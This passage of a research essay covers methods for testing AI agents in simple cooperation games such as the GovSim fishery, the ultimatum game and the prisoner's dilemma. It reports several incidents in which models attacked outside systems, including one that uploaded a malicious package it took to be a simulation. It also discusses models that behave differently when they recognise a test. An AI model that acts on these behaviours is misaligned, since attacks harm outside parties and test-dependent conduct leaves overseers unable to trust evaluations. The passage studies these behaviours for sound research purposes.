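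Bin Tareaf grades claims in three tiers. A claim is exploratory if it holds in one model. It is robust if it also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the changed set-ups in three model families and does not reverse when the payoffs change. A transferable claim must also match human data in size and mechanism. Only one finding, that groups converge on a shared name, was robust, and none was transferable.

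### The same fishery with a different story

GovSim is a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource. In its fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then talk, and the remaining fish double. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each per month without depleting a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

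*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with eight of the original models. It ran each model only three times, but every model passed or failed as it had before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept the fishery going for all 12 months, and the other six models exhausted it within two months.

Curvo and colleagues then changed the story from fishing to a shared house where rubbish builds up and the residents have to remove it. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Of the eight models that had failed at fishing and also played this version, five survived all 12 months in every run. One suggested reason is loss aversion, a tendency to try harder to avoid losses than to achieve gains. But the agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing, so the familiar story of household chores may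 have given them a solution.

Results from identical agents did not always carry over to mixed groups either. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo each managed the lake almost perfectly when all five agents used the same model. When GPT-4o-mini replaced one of the five, the DeepSeek groups still lasted 12 months, but the GPT-4-turbo groups lasted less than four months on average.

### Misalignment made on purpose

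Researchers deliberately made the agents misaligned in most of these experiments, and agents that come out of ordinary training may behave differently. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. In one of the assessment's simulations, modelled on another company's incident, an agent could obtain a secret only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so in any run.

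One of those eight, Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of a different scenario, far more than any other production model. An experimenter grading alignment only on the Hugging Face scenario would have given Mythos 5 a perfect score.

Developers could produce more natural alignment levels by branching off an ordinary training run. Anthropic did this from a midpoint in Mythos 5's training, adding more exercises that rewarded the model for respecting limits. On a 1-to-10 scale where 10 is worst, the new branch averaged about 2.8 for twisting evidence in its reasoning to justify its actions, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Researchers outside the company would need access to such branches to use them as alignment levels in game experiments.

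### Payoffs that nobody receives

A language model doesn't gain or lose anything when it reads that a move earns 10 points. In the scaling experiment described earlier, multiplying every payoff changed cooperation, although it should have had no effect. Agents can also ignore consequences that should matter. Järviniemi and colleagues found that whether an agent's misbehaviour would achieve its purpose made little difference, though they may have signalled this to the agents too subtly.

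Bin Tareaf tested how models respond to payoffs with an ultimatum game over 100 points. When refusing an offer paid the responder 40 points instead of nothing, only one of the 12 models set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Bin Tareaf treats that as the only correct response, but this assumes a selfish responder. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, a responder that values the proposer's points at more than a third of its own (α above 1/3) should accept even 10 points, because the proposer then gets 90. Qwen3-8B, which accepted every offer, may have been altruistic or may have ignored the payoffs.

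Two other models lowered their thresholds when refusing began to earn a payoff, so they accepted worse offers, which no value of α explains. The only model with a threshold of 40 was also the only one trained for reasoning, so larger reasoning models may respond to payoffs better than the rest of this group.

Models can also apply lessons from famous games where those lessons no longer hold. Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Chupilkin's finding that games with a known end always led to war may partly reflect the same habit. Running a version of that game in which peace is always the best choice would test this.

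In real deployments, companies also retrain or replace systems that lose money, much as profitable farms displace others in Chassang's economy. A simulation with fixed models leaves out this pressure, so it may understate how much game structure matters.

### When agents recognise a test

Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it examined represents the difference somewhere in its internal activity. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was in a test that the results would not have been reliable.

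The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, but cites an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from them made misbehaviour more likely in some scenarios. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

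That experiment suggests that tests make models look better than they are. Anthropic's incidents suggest that tests can also make them look worse. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

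Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of this evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In Anthropic's later simulation of these attacks, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had described something about the situation as fake. The situation was fake, so it is hard to know how they would act in a real system. Agents in a toy game may also correctly see that the situation is fake, and do things they would not do if they thought the consequences were real.

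Repeating a test can't show why an agent responds to signs of testing. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, within the test, an agent that has merely learned the quirks of tests looks the same as one that behaves well for strategic reasons.

The greatest danger in a factorial experiment is that some cells look more like tests than others. Järviniemi and colleagues found that factors such as a goal conflict could as much as double the odds that Claude 4.5 models mentioned being in a test. Suppose agents always cooperate when they recognise a test and cooperate 60% of the time otherwise. If a harsh game doubles the odds of recognition, so that agents recognise the test in half of runs instead of a third, measured cooperation rises from 73% to 80%, even though the payoffs had no direct effect. Experimenters should therefore report how often agents mention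 a test in each cell.

### The case for simple environments

More realistic environments may not solve these problems. Models could still detect that Anthropic's simulations were artificial, even though the simulations were far more elaborate than a prisoner's dilemma. A detailed world also contains more accidental clues and more features that might explain a result.

In a simple game, the experimenter can work out the right answer in advance. For example, the donation game's variance shares follow from a one-line rule, so anyone can check whether an analysis recovers them. Such a check showed that the flat surrogate surface discussed earlier missed a third of the variance. Nobody knows the true shares for a real market, so the same mistake there could go unnoticed.

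Repeating a simple experiment also takes little computing, so other researchers can check the results and the original researchers can test their own explanations. Bin Tareaf ran all 12 models on one consumer graphics card, and Curvo and colleagues had only about 70 hours of computing time.

One such test overturned Bin Tareaf's first conclusion about how groups agree on a name. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose from ten names, which every agent saw in the same order. Several models agreed from the first interaction, apparently without negotiating. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, most models still agreed, but they had to negotiate and took about one and a half to two and a half times as long. The extra test took a few hours of computation. Finding the detail responsible would have been much harder in a large simulated city with hundreds of shared details.

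These advantages support claims that an effect is possible and help explain its direction. They can't show that a simple game includes the features that matter most in a real system, such as reputation, law or the option to leave.

### Ways to raise confidence

An experimenter can treat the environment as a random factor by sampling several games and stories from the population the claim covers. Suppose alignment raises cooperation by 20 points on average, but the effect has a standard deviation of 25 points across environments. Four environments give a 95% interval of about −20 to 60 points, however many runs each one has. Sixteen environments narrow it to about 7 to 33. If the effects follow a normal distribution, alignment still lowers cooperation in about a fifth of environments.

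Variants of one story shouldn't count as separate environments. Experimenters should also avoid adjusting an environment until the expected effect appears. If a researcher rewrites a scenario containing a threat until the agent misbehaves, then removes the threat, misbehaviour will tend to fall even if the threat had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their scenarios because misbehaviour was rare at first, but they tested each adjustment on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

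Next, the experimenter can set aside one environment and predict its results before running it. The prediction should give the direction of each effect and a range for each share, and it should be more accurate than the average from the earlier environments. The new environment also needs to differ enough from the earlier ones to test whether results carry over. Magistrali and Shani's predictions were accurate to within 0.01, but they were for the same game with different numbers of misaligned agents. Someone who had seen only GovSim's fishery would probably have expected the same eight models to fail with rubbish, and would have been wrong about five of them.

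Deployed systems can provide a check on the direction of an effect found in a toy environment. If a marketplace raises its fine for cheating, or replaces its agents' model while keeping the rules the same, its operator can see from the logs whether cheating rises or falls. Introducing the change for some traders before others helps separate its effect from other changes at the time. Such changes are much less useful for checking how much alignment and rules each contribute, because the two rarely vary independently in real markets.

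When experiments on a live system would be too dangerous, researchers can replay the record of a real incident with one detail changed. Anthropic did this with an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In replays of the unchanged record, the model accessed or attacked the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was long established made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. These replays cover only one incident, but they show that a clearer rule would have made the model less likely to access or attack the site.
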